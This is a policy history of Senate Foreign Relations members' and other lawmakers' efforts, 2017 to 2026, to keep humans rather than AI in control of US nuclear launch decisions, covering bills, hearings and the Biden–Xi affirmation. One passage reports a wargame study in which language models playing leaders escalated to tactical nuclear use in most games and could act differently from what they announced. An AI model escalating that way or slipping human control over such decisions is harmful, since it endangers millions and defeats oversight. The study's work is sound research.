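# Senate Foreign Relations Committee Members and Human Control of Nuclear Launch Decisions, 2017 to 2026

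## Who can order a nuclear launch, and what the committee could do about it before 2023

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Since 2023, members of Congress have tried to also require by law that a person, not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, make the decision to launch. Congress enacted a short statement of policy on the subject in December 2024, and members have kept introducing bills since. Three Democratic senators matter to this history: Edward Markey of Massachusetts, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Chris Coons of Delaware. Each has sat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which handles treaties, diplomacy and declarations of war. But the Armed Services Committee holds most of the Senate's power over how a launch works.

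### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, inform the President and carry launch orders. Some analysts count about 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

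Suppose an enemy fired missiles at the United States. Going by a companion brief from the Congressional Research Service on launch authority, and by testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the transcript of a 2017 hearing, events would run roughly like this:

1. Infrared satellites detect the launch and ground radars track the missiles. Software collates the data. Operators and command centers see it in real time, and people judge whether it shows an attack.
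2. Military leaders bring the President into an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others. They describe the attack and explain the options.
3. The President decides. A military aide carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The President can pick one or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, to draw up another.
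4. The President authenticates the order with personal codes, reportedly from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The codes prove who is speaking. They are no test of whether the order is wise or legal.
5. The order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, then over satellites and relay aircraft to the crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos, who carry it out. An Air Force two-person rule stops any single individual in the chain from launching alone. The President is the one exception.

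Software already does a good deal in the launch process, mostly in informing the decision and executing it. The warning system combines two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls "dual phenomenology". US officials describe their policy as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act at the critical steps of informing, deciding and executing. But that person still sees the attack through whatever the software displays, so informing is the hardest step to write a rule for.

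It is also the step with the most pressure to automate. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts give the President less than 10 minutes to understand the warning, review the options and choose. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

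### Sole authority

The President has "sole authority" to order a nuclear launch, which means that no one else's consent is needed at any step. Advisers can object, and officers can raise legal doubts, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The chain of command runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the commander of Strategic Command. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command.

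A President can also order a launch without warning of an incoming attack. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to a President ordering first use other than the laws of armed conflict.

The source of this power affects what Congress can do about it. The Service treats it as inherent in the President's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* instead traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first codified in 1948 by adopting a paper known as NSC-30. Congress has room to legislate if the power rests mainly on tradition, but if it rests mainly on the Constitution, a law that gave somebody else a veto might not survive a challenge.

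### Who in the Senate writes the rules

Senate rules, reprinted in the Foreign Relations Committee's *Membership and Jurisdiction of Subcommittees* (2023), give the committee jurisdiction over treaties and executive agreements, relations with other countries, intervention abroad and declarations of war. So it can ask whether a President may start a nuclear war, press for arms control talks and consider any resulting treaty.

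The Senate Armed Services Committee has jurisdiction over the nuclear command, control, and communications system (NC3). It and its House counterpart draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. Congress has repeatedly used the NDAA to intervene in NC3, and the Congressional Research Service lists several cases. The fiscal year 2014 act set up a council to oversee the national leadership's command system. The fiscal year 2022 act ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons and NC3, partly to prevent cyber risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use.

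The Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees overlapped only a little. *Committee and Subcommittee Assignments for the One Hundred Eighteenth Congress* (Merlino, 2023) gives the official list for March 30, 2023. Jeanne Shaheen, Tim Kaine and Tammy Duckworth sat on both committees, but none of them was on the Armed Services subcommittee for strategic forces. Elizabeth Warren, who co-sponsored Markey's nuclear bills, was on that subcommittee. Markey, Merkley and Coons had no seat on Armed Services.

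A Senate Foreign Relations Committee list for 2015–16 includes Markey and Coons. Markey, Merkley and Coons all appear on the roster in the 2017 hearing transcript and again in a committee print (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2019). *Ranking Member Risch and Chairman Menendez Announce SFRC Subcommittee Assignments* lists subcommittee assignments for Markey and Merkley in 2021–22. The committee's roster of February 27, 2023 includes Merkley and Coons but not Markey, and Merlino's list from a month later shows the same. Markey was therefore a former member when he introduced the AI launch bill that April. Merkley and Coons are still on the committee's current list.

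### The November 2017 hearing

On November 14, 2017, the committee held a hearing on the President's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, the first on the topic by a foreign relations committee in either chamber since 1976. Markey had asked for the hearing several weeks earlier. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and Senator Chris Murphy told the witnesses that members feared an unstable President might order a strike wildly at odds with the national interest.

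The witnesses were General Robert Kehler, a retired commander of Strategic Command; Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University; and Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy. Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use and never go off by accident or without authority, but measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. He also distinguished between the military waking the President with news of an attack and the President waking the military to demand a strike. In the first case, the President has minutes to decide, and the system will carry out the order. In the second, many people have to cooperate, and they will ask why.

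Senators mostly argued about whether those people act as a check on the President. Kehler said officers must refuse an illegal order, and that if he had doubts as commander, he would have told the President he was not ready to proceed. Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, and Kehler replied, "I do not know exactly." McKeon said the President could tell the Secretary of Defense to order the commander to act and, if that failed, could replace either of them, though by then the country would have a constitutional crisis. Markey thought this offered no protection because the President had hired nearly everyone involved. Senator James Risch, by contrast, wanted North Korea's leaders to understand that the President would decide quickly and that lawyers would not be arguing about proportionality in the heat of battle.

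The Congressional Research Service has since taken a view closer to Markey's worry than to Kehler's assurance. It expects legal objections to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

McKeon was firmer than the others about starting a war. He said the Constitution requires a President to get authorization from Congress before going to war with a nuclear-armed state, unless there has been an attack or one is imminent. Yet he opposed changing the decision process inside the executive branch. When Senator Tom Udall suggested that a second official, perhaps the Vice President, sign off on any first strike, McKeon answered that hard cases make bad law, and his colleagues broadly agreed.

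None of the three recommended legislation. Feaver thought some proposals deserved study. Kehler wanted better training and more money for NC3, though he acknowledged that the committee had no jurisdiction over that funding.

### The first-use bills

Markey and Representative Ted Lieu of California had already proposed a bill to stop any President from launching a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war. The first version dates from 2016, when Barack Obama was President (Council for Livable World, *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear*, 2017), so it was not originally a response to Trump. The Senate referred the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2017* (U.S. Senate, 2017) to the Foreign Relations Committee, and it never got out of committee. Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bill in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Merkley co-sponsored the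 last two versions, but Coons was not among the original co-sponsors of either.

The effect of such a bill depends on the kind of clause it contains. A "sense of Congress" records an opinion. A "statement of policy" declares what US policy is, and officials may well follow it, but it does not prohibit any action or cut off funding. A funding prohibition has legal force. Officials may not spend federal money on the barred activity, and those who do can face penalties. The first-use bill contains a declaration of policy, but its operative clause is a funding prohibition. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, summarizes the 2023 text as barring federal funds for a first strike unless a congressional declaration of war authorizes it.

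Nobody would be auditing accounts during a nuclear crisis, so any effect of the prohibition would probably come through the legal advice that Kehler described. An officer who must refuse illegal orders could cite a statute, which is a stronger basis for refusal than a judgment about proportionality.

The bill would still have done nothing about automation. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval for Nuclear* (2019), a strike counts as first use if the President has not determined that the enemy launched first. That definition presupposes a human President. It also excludes retaliation, where time pressure would make it most tempting to hand the decision to a machine. A law requiring a human decision, in turn, would not stop one President from ordering a launch alone. Markey objected in 2017 that "no one human being"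 should have this power, and in 2023 he took up the question of whether a human being would exercise it at all.

Automation was about the only subject at the 2017 hearing that nobody disputed. "Nothing happens automatically," Kehler said of the existing system. Feaver said that removing people from the launch sequence had been possible for decades, but that every generation of leaders had thought it foolhardy. Merkley brought up more than a dozen false alarms, including a 1960 warning set off by the rising moon and a 1995 Russian alert over a Norwegian research rocket. Feaver answered that in such cases the people assessing the alarm had recognized it as false.

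### What the executive branch had promised by February 2023

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also urged the United States to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. These recommendations were not binding and covered only authorization. China joined a comparable statement in November 2024.

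The United States, Britain and France went further in a joint paper of July 2022 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use. A later US statement, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, uses the same phrase. It covers the warnings and advice that come before a decision as well as the crews who carry it out. The pledge was political and had no means of verification.

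That October the Pentagon published the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. In the line that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. On this wording, a machine could neither start nor call off a strike on its own. The quoted line does not specify which actions are "critical", so it does not settle how much of the warning process software may take over.

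Pentagon Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, often comes up in the same discussions, but it governs weapons rather than launch decisions. It defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A ballistic missile flying to preset coordinates does not select its target, so it falls outside the definition even if software gave the order to fire it.

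In February 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The original version repeated the three-power language on nuclear decisions, and the department invited every other government to adopt it. The declaration was expressly non-binding, and no other country had endorsed it at its launch. A President could have dropped any of these executive commitments without a vote in Congress.

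## The 2023 bill to bar artificial intelligence from launching nuclear weapons

Two months after the State Department's declaration, a few members of Congress tried to write the executive branch's promises into law. Ted Lieu introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) in the House on April 26, with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Edward Markey introduced the Senate version (U.S. Congress, 2023) on May 1, with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. The two texts differ only in small points of wording.

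The House sent its bill, H.R. 2894, to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs Committees, but the Senate sent S. 1394 only to Armed Services. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which had received the first-use bill in 2017, therefore had no formal part in this one. Merkley was the only Senate sponsor on Foreign Relations at the time, and Chris Coons was not a sponsor.

All the Republican support was in the House. Lieu's bill eventually had 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service (2023). BillTrack50 lists Adam Schiff of California, who later moved to the Senate, among them.

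### Why the sponsors wanted a statute

In a press release reprinted by the Massachusetts news site Framingham Source, the sponsors presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. They did not accuse the Pentagon of planning such a change. The commitment to keep a human in the loop was in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which a later administration could rewrite. The sponsors wanted to write the commitment into law and to follow the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's advice that the United States affirm it publicly.

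Lieu called this "responsible foresight" about a technology whose future nobody could predict. Buck thought that the military could often use AI appropriately, but that using it to launch nuclear weapons without a human chain of command would be "reckless". Senator Edward Markey's office (2023) had announced the reintroduction of Markey and Lieu's first-use bill 12 days earlier, on April 14. The AI bill did not change the President's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, which probably made it easier for Republicans to sign on.

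The bill was much narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023), for example, described it as seeking a human element in all the protocols and systems that govern US nuclear weapons.

### The text, clause by clause

The bill opens with nine findings, which give reasons but impose no duties. Several restate the executive commitments, and one of these quotes the AI commission's advice to "seek similar commitments from Russia and China". The bill does not direct anyone to negotiate, though a statute might have given American diplomats something firmer to offer than a policy document.

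Other findings rest on humanitarian law, the rules that limit harm to civilians in war. They cite a treaty ban on the indiscriminate use of weapons, the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, and a 2021 report in which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic argued that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. The last finding is that human control and human legal judgment are essential in nuclear command.

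This argument supports less than the sponsors seem to have wanted. The treaty language comes from rules on mines and booby traps, which is why it refers to the "placement" of weapons. Another finding is that a large nuclear war would kill millions of people and cause agricultural failure, but that would be just as true if a President had ordered it. Humanitarian law does require someone to weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians, and the sponsors argue that only a person can do so.

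The bill then states the sense of Congress that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot properly comply with humanitarian law, and that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The second statement is the only one in the bill that directly addresses AI and the launch decision, and it isn't binding.

The binding part is a funding prohibition. It bars federal spending, in any fiscal year, on using an autonomous weapons system "that is not subject to meaningful human control" for either of two purposes:

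1. launching a nuclear weapon; or
2. selecting or engaging the targets of such a launch.

The prohibition is permanent, unlike most limits in a yearly spending bill. But it covers only use, so the Pentagon could still research, build and test a system it could never lawfully use. The clause also does not require the human in control to be the President.

The bill's effect depends on two definitions. It defines "autonomous weapons system" by the version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 in force on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not later loosen the law by revising the directive. It defines "meaningful human control" as human control of both the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of use.

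The definition lists what a person must control but does not define control. It does not specify what the person must know, how long they must have to think, or whether they must realistically be able to refuse.

### Three test cases

The bill would forbid an automatic retaliation system in which a computer chose targets and fired once sensors had detected nuclear explosions on American soil and the President had stopped responding. The bill's definition requires a human to control the time of use, and in this system the computer would decide when to fire, even if an officer had switched it on a week earlier.

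But a government lawyer could argue that the prohibition doesn't cover a computer that merely releases a war plan people wrote years before, because the computer selects no targets and so falls outside the directive's definition. Another lawyer could answer that choosing whether to fire and which plan to use is a kind of selection, and that the bill's title and the sense of Congress make its purpose obvious. The second reading seems better, but it is uncomfortable that the sponsors' central case is open to dispute. The word "use" is also a problem, because keeping such a system on standby as a threat might not count as using it to launch anything.

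In the second case, AI software combines satellite and radar data and generates a warning to the President that an attack is under way. The President has eight minutes to respond, believes the warning and orders retaliation. The bill permits this because a person made the decision and people carried it out. It would permit the same launch even if the warning was wrong and nobody could have checked it in time.

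The bill was meant to codify existing policy, so it is odd that its funding prohibition does not mention informing the President's decision. The posture review's commitment covers actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision, and the bill's findings quote that line in full. Had Congress passed the bill as written, an important part of the policy would have remained up to the executive branch.

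In the third and hardest case, an AI program draws up a list of targets, an officer approves it without reading it, and the list goes into the plans from which the President chooses. On a literal reading, the program is probably not an autonomous weapons system. The prohibition mentions selecting targets, but the directive's definition requires a system that can both select and engage them, and planning software doesn't fire anything. The prohibition would therefore not apply, however careless the officer was.

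If the program were part of a larger system that did meet the definition, the question would be whether signing the target list without reading it amounts to human control. The officer could have rejected the list, so a human formally had control, but in practice no human selected any of the targets. The bill's text supports either view. Requiring an independent human check, or enough time to carry one out, would have settled the matter, but the bill does not require either.

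### Objections and replies

When the bill came out, Mikael Thalen asked in *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke* whether it was a product of paranoia, a necessary safeguard or a futile measure. Each view has some merit.

One charge against the bill is that it is paranoid, because it forbids something nobody plans to do. Fox News reported in the summer of 2023 that senior military leaders said they already followed the principle of human control. Its evidence was thin, since it cited AI advisers at Central Command, which does not run the nuclear forces, and they were talking about tactical decisions. General Kehler's 2017 testimony that "nothing happens automatically" is better evidence for the same point.

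The sponsors could accept all of these objections. They wanted to bind future administrations, and it is easier to forbid a system before it has a budget, contractors and supporters in Congress. If the Pentagon has no plans for such a system, the law would also barely constrain it. This reply is persuasive on the automatic retaliation system, but it also means that the bill would have had no immediate effect.

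A second worry is that a statute would weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope to kill the President before any order to retaliate went out, or might doubt that a President would give the order. A machine that retaliates automatically removes both the hope and the doubt. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A statute would publicly give up that advantage in advance.

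But an automatic system would also retaliate after a false alarm. In the 1960 and 1995 incidents that Merkley raised at the 2017 hearing, people recognized the warnings as false, and automatic retaliation would have left them no chance to do so. Payne also cites James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy and argues that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling on which stability depends. The United States has less need of automatic retaliation than a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy at once, because its missile submarines can survive a first strike and wait for a human order. Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys, which measure how people perceive a threat, and governments might behave differently in a real crisis.

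The most serious objection to the bill is that it does not cover AI that shapes human judgment. Software could classify a false alarm as an attack, omit an option from those shown to the President, or recommend a strike with more confidence than the data justify. The President would still make the decision, but would base it on what the software presented. The Arms Control Association noted in *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI* that some analysts already feared automation would dilute human control of launch decisions.

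A defender of the bill could reply that Congress cannot simply ban software from the warning process, because the process already depends on it. AI might also catch false alarms that tired operators would miss. A useful rule would have to cover independent sensors, testing and how the system displays uncertainty, which would take a much longer bill, probably one for the Armed Services Committees to write. That is a fair reason to start with the launch decision, but the second test case is still just as dangerous.

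### What simulated crises add

An experiment by Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, gives some idea of how language models behave when they make the decision alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

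At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, but all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when it faced a deadline. This effect of deadlines is worrying because the shortage of time is the main reason anyone would want to automate nuclear decisions.

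Still, 21 games is a small number, and a different scenario or prompt might have produced different results. No real people were at risk, and the models may have treated the crisis as a contest to win. The games included nuclear options by design, so the 95% figure does not estimate how often an AI would start a nuclear war.

Payne's games also don't directly test the objection about advice, because the models played the leaders, and the bill was already aimed at machines that decide. A model that escalates as a leader might also give escalatory advice, but the games can't show whether a President would follow it or whether human advisers would talk the President out of it. Testing that would require people to play the President, with an AI adviser and a few minutes to decide.

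### The attempt to attach it to the defense bill

Neither version of the bill got out of committee. Members often try to attach stalled bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, and Markey and Lieu both tried this with the act for fiscal year 2024.

The House Armed Services Committee had already taken up a related amendment in June 2023. A markup log from the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) lists the amendment, by Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, which required a report on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The committee grouped it with other amendments for joint consideration. The report would not have restricted the use of AI, but it would have covered the warning systems that Lieu's bill left out.

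Later that month Lieu filed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), the version of the defense bill headed to the House floor. The amendment dropped the funding prohibition and required the Secretary of Defense to ensure meaningful human control over the launch of "any nuclear weapon". It also dropped the term "autonomous weapons system", so it covered a computer that fires at preset targets, which the earlier wording had not. Two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zachary Nunn of Iowa, supported it along with several Democrats.

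On July 10 Lieu replaced it with a revised *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023). He kept the same duty but removed the definition of meaningful human control. Removing the definition may have made the text easier to accept, and it would have left the Pentagon to work out what the phrase required.

Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader amendment. Fox News reported that it would have required the Defense Department to follow the State Department's February declaration, including its language on informing nuclear decisions. Of the 2023 proposals, this came closest to addressing the AI warning system in the second test case.

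Members had proposed more than 1,300 amendments, and the Republican-controlled House Rules Committee chose which ones would get a vote. Lieu's is missing from the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *Amendments to H.R. 2670*. Lynch's only entry concerns suicide prevention. Buck has an AI amendment on the list, but it concerns fragmentation among the Pentagon's AI offices. The House adopted that amendment by voice vote, in a package with dozens of others.

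In the Senate, Markey filed more than a dozen amendments in July, including one based on the AI launch bill, according to Fox News (2023). He made his appeal just before the 78th anniversary of the first nuclear test. Kai Bird, co-author of a biography of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met him and endorsed the legislation, according to another Fox News report. But in the Congressional Record (2023) for July 18, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer welcomed a different AI amendment, which he had worked on with Senators Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich and described as taking "early initial steps" on AI. It went into the managers' package, a set of amendments the bill's managers agreed to accept.

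The launch rule seems to have dropped out at this stage. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2023) compares the nuclear provisions of the two chambers' bills and lists no clause on human control of launches in either. The center's *Final Summary* (2023) lists none in the finished act. Both summaries are selective, but they include details such as quarterly reports on a sea-launched cruise missile, and an arms control group is unlikely to have overlooked a new rule on who may launch.

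Lieu tried again in September with an amendment to the yearly defense spending bill, *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). Its single sentence would have barred the use of money from that act only to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The amendment again left "meaningful human control" undefined.

The original bill expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the 2023 act as defunct. By then, the House version of the next year's NDAA had declared a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear decisions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, while the Senate version had no equivalent.

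## The Biden–Xi affirmation and the first statute, 2023 to 2024

While the launch bill stalled in Congress, the Biden administration tried to persuade other governments to adopt the same principle. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described a plan for a global accord that would bar AI from authorizing nuclear use without a human in the decision loop, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. The administration obtained only a one-sentence affirmation from China, in November 2024. A month later Congress enacted its own policy statement, which covers a different part of the launch process.

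### Woodside, November 2023

President Biden, a former chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, met China's President Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. Days earlier, the *South China Morning Post* had cited unnamed sources who expected the two to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Experts in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) doubted that either side would accept a binding ban but thought a softer statement was possible.

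Biden and Xi made no statement on AI in nuclear command at their 2023 meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that they agreed to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, but it doesn't mention AI in nuclear command. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI outcome "a modest deliverable". According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep discussing nuclear command with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

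Other governments besides China were hesitant. Two days before the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained why the United States had cut the nuclear passage from its Political Declaration on military AI. Jenkins said that many governments welcomed the passage but others, which she did not name, wanted much more discussion, and that the administration did not want the passage to become a "stumbling block".

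Most explanations of China's reluctance come from Americans. Lawfare suggested that the offer may have looked worthless because the United States had already bound itself to the same principle. People also tend to value a proposal less simply because a rival made it. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, cited Chinese suspicion of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and added that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. A deal with Washington would have put China visibly at odds with Moscow.

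*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025), by a Tsinghua University professor, traces this suspicion partly to limits on nuclear testing. When China signed the 1996 test ban treaty, it had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050, and Chinese officials came to see arms control as a way for stronger powers to lock in a lead. Wu was writing about risk reduction in general. A promise to keep humans in charge would not cap China's arsenal, but any attempt to verify it would reduce the secrecy that Beijing relies on to protect its smaller force.

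### Geneva and Seoul

On May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the pledge that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. Fox News quoted him as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." According to The News International, Dean thought such a statement would be welcome "in a P5 context", meaning the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers.

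Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI risk. According to a White House (2024) statement, the Americans came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. Neither side's list includes its defense ministry, so the talks were unlikely to settle anything about nuclear command. The statement does not mention nuclear weapons, but it records American concern about Chinese misuse of AI. In the Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and objected to US "restrictions and pressure".

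American participants later gave a harsher account. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. China's readout confirms that its side raised the US restrictions. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, complained that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats. That is a little unfair, since China's list of participants included its science and industry ministries.

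It is less clear whether China refused a nuclear pledge outright in Geneva. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it had, after Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation, spoke at a conference that June. But the newspaper paraphrased him on that point. In the remarks it quoted, Chhabra stated the American position and said that all countries should "sign up to that". This is decent evidence that China had not agreed, but it does little to show that China claimed a right to let machines decide. At the same conference, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, suggested that China might be willing to discuss AI as a nuclear topic even though it would not discuss limits on its arsenal.

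In September 2024 China also did not adopt a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Fortune (2024) reported that the blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Experts told GZERO that China had indicated support at the United Nations for keeping powerful weapons under human control, but had avoided direct official statements about nuclear launch.

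Jenkins testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the day after the Geneva talks, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). China had given no substantive answer to three American proposals, on missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline and avoiding incidents in space. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked about a Chinese proposal on no first use. Jenkins replied that it would have to go through the interagency process, and questioned how China's no-first-use policy fitted with its nuclear buildup.

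### The October 2024 memorandum

Three weeks before the two presidents met again, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Its nuclear rule is in a companion document, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security", which a committee of deputies to the President's top security officials could revise. Liang (2024) explains in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that the framework sorts the AI uses it regulates into three groups: prohibited uses, high-impact uses, and uses that affect federal personnel. Agencies must manage the risks of the last two but can seek a yearly waiver, which is not available for prohibited uses.

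One of the framework's prohibitions is on using AI to remove a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. The wording comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but the framework turned what had been a commitment into an order to agencies. Of the American texts of 2023 and 2024, the framework most clearly restricted AI in the warning process.

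The rule only stops an agency from removing the person. An officer who has two minutes to look at a software-generated warning, and passes it on, is still in the loop. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the framework as a whole mostly let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce risks. A new President could also cancel the framework, and Republicans had already campaigned on revoking Biden's main executive order on AI.

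### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

The sentence does not mention AI. It is linked to AI by the sentence before it, which is about the risks of AI systems, and the one after it, which is about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" the need for human control rather than "affirmed" it, and the sentence on military AI is missing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear line came at the end of the main text and suggested this might reflect Chinese reluctance.

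But a few hours later the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" and includes the sentence on military AI missing from the first. So the two governments' versions are very close, and the verb in the ministry's first account probably means little.

Each government published its own summary, and neither president signed anything. The summaries share a statement of principle, which later descriptions often make sound firmer. Sullivan, for example, said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that both countries had agreed to "ensure" that the launch decision would never pass to an AI. The summaries record only that the leaders saw a *need* for human control.

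The readouts also leave "human control" undefined. During a crisis, a leader could switch on an automatic retaliation system, like the one that raised problems for the 2023 bill, and claim to have made the decision personally, in advance. Neither readout rules out that claim. Russia, which had no part in the Lima affirmation, reportedly still has a system of roughly this kind, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand".

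Neither country can check what the other is doing. Sullivan has pointed out that algorithms, unlike missiles and warheads, have no signatures that can be detected and counted. Even if China let inspectors into a command post, engineers could change the software the next day. Nearly a year after Lima, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) found in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that both countries were still opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems.

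The largest gap in the Lima sentence is warning and advice, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Western pledge covers actions critical to informing a decision, and the Seoul blueprint referred to "all actions". The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that the consensus on launch authority draws attention away from a harder problem, that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. The narrower wording may help explain why China could accept the Lima text two months after rejecting Seoul's, but Sullivan did not say whether it did. Asked whether Beijing had moved, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

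### A first step or a costless one

Discussing the affirmation in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk of two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", and said, "You need to start somewhere."

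The Biden–Xi affirmation can easily be read as requiring no change from either country, since the United States was restating its own policy and no evidence had emerged that China planned anything different. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast who had interviewed several former heads of US Strategic Command said they were adamant about keeping a human in the loop. The speaker concluded that launch authority "isn't really the issue" compared with the spread of AI through the rest of the nuclear system.

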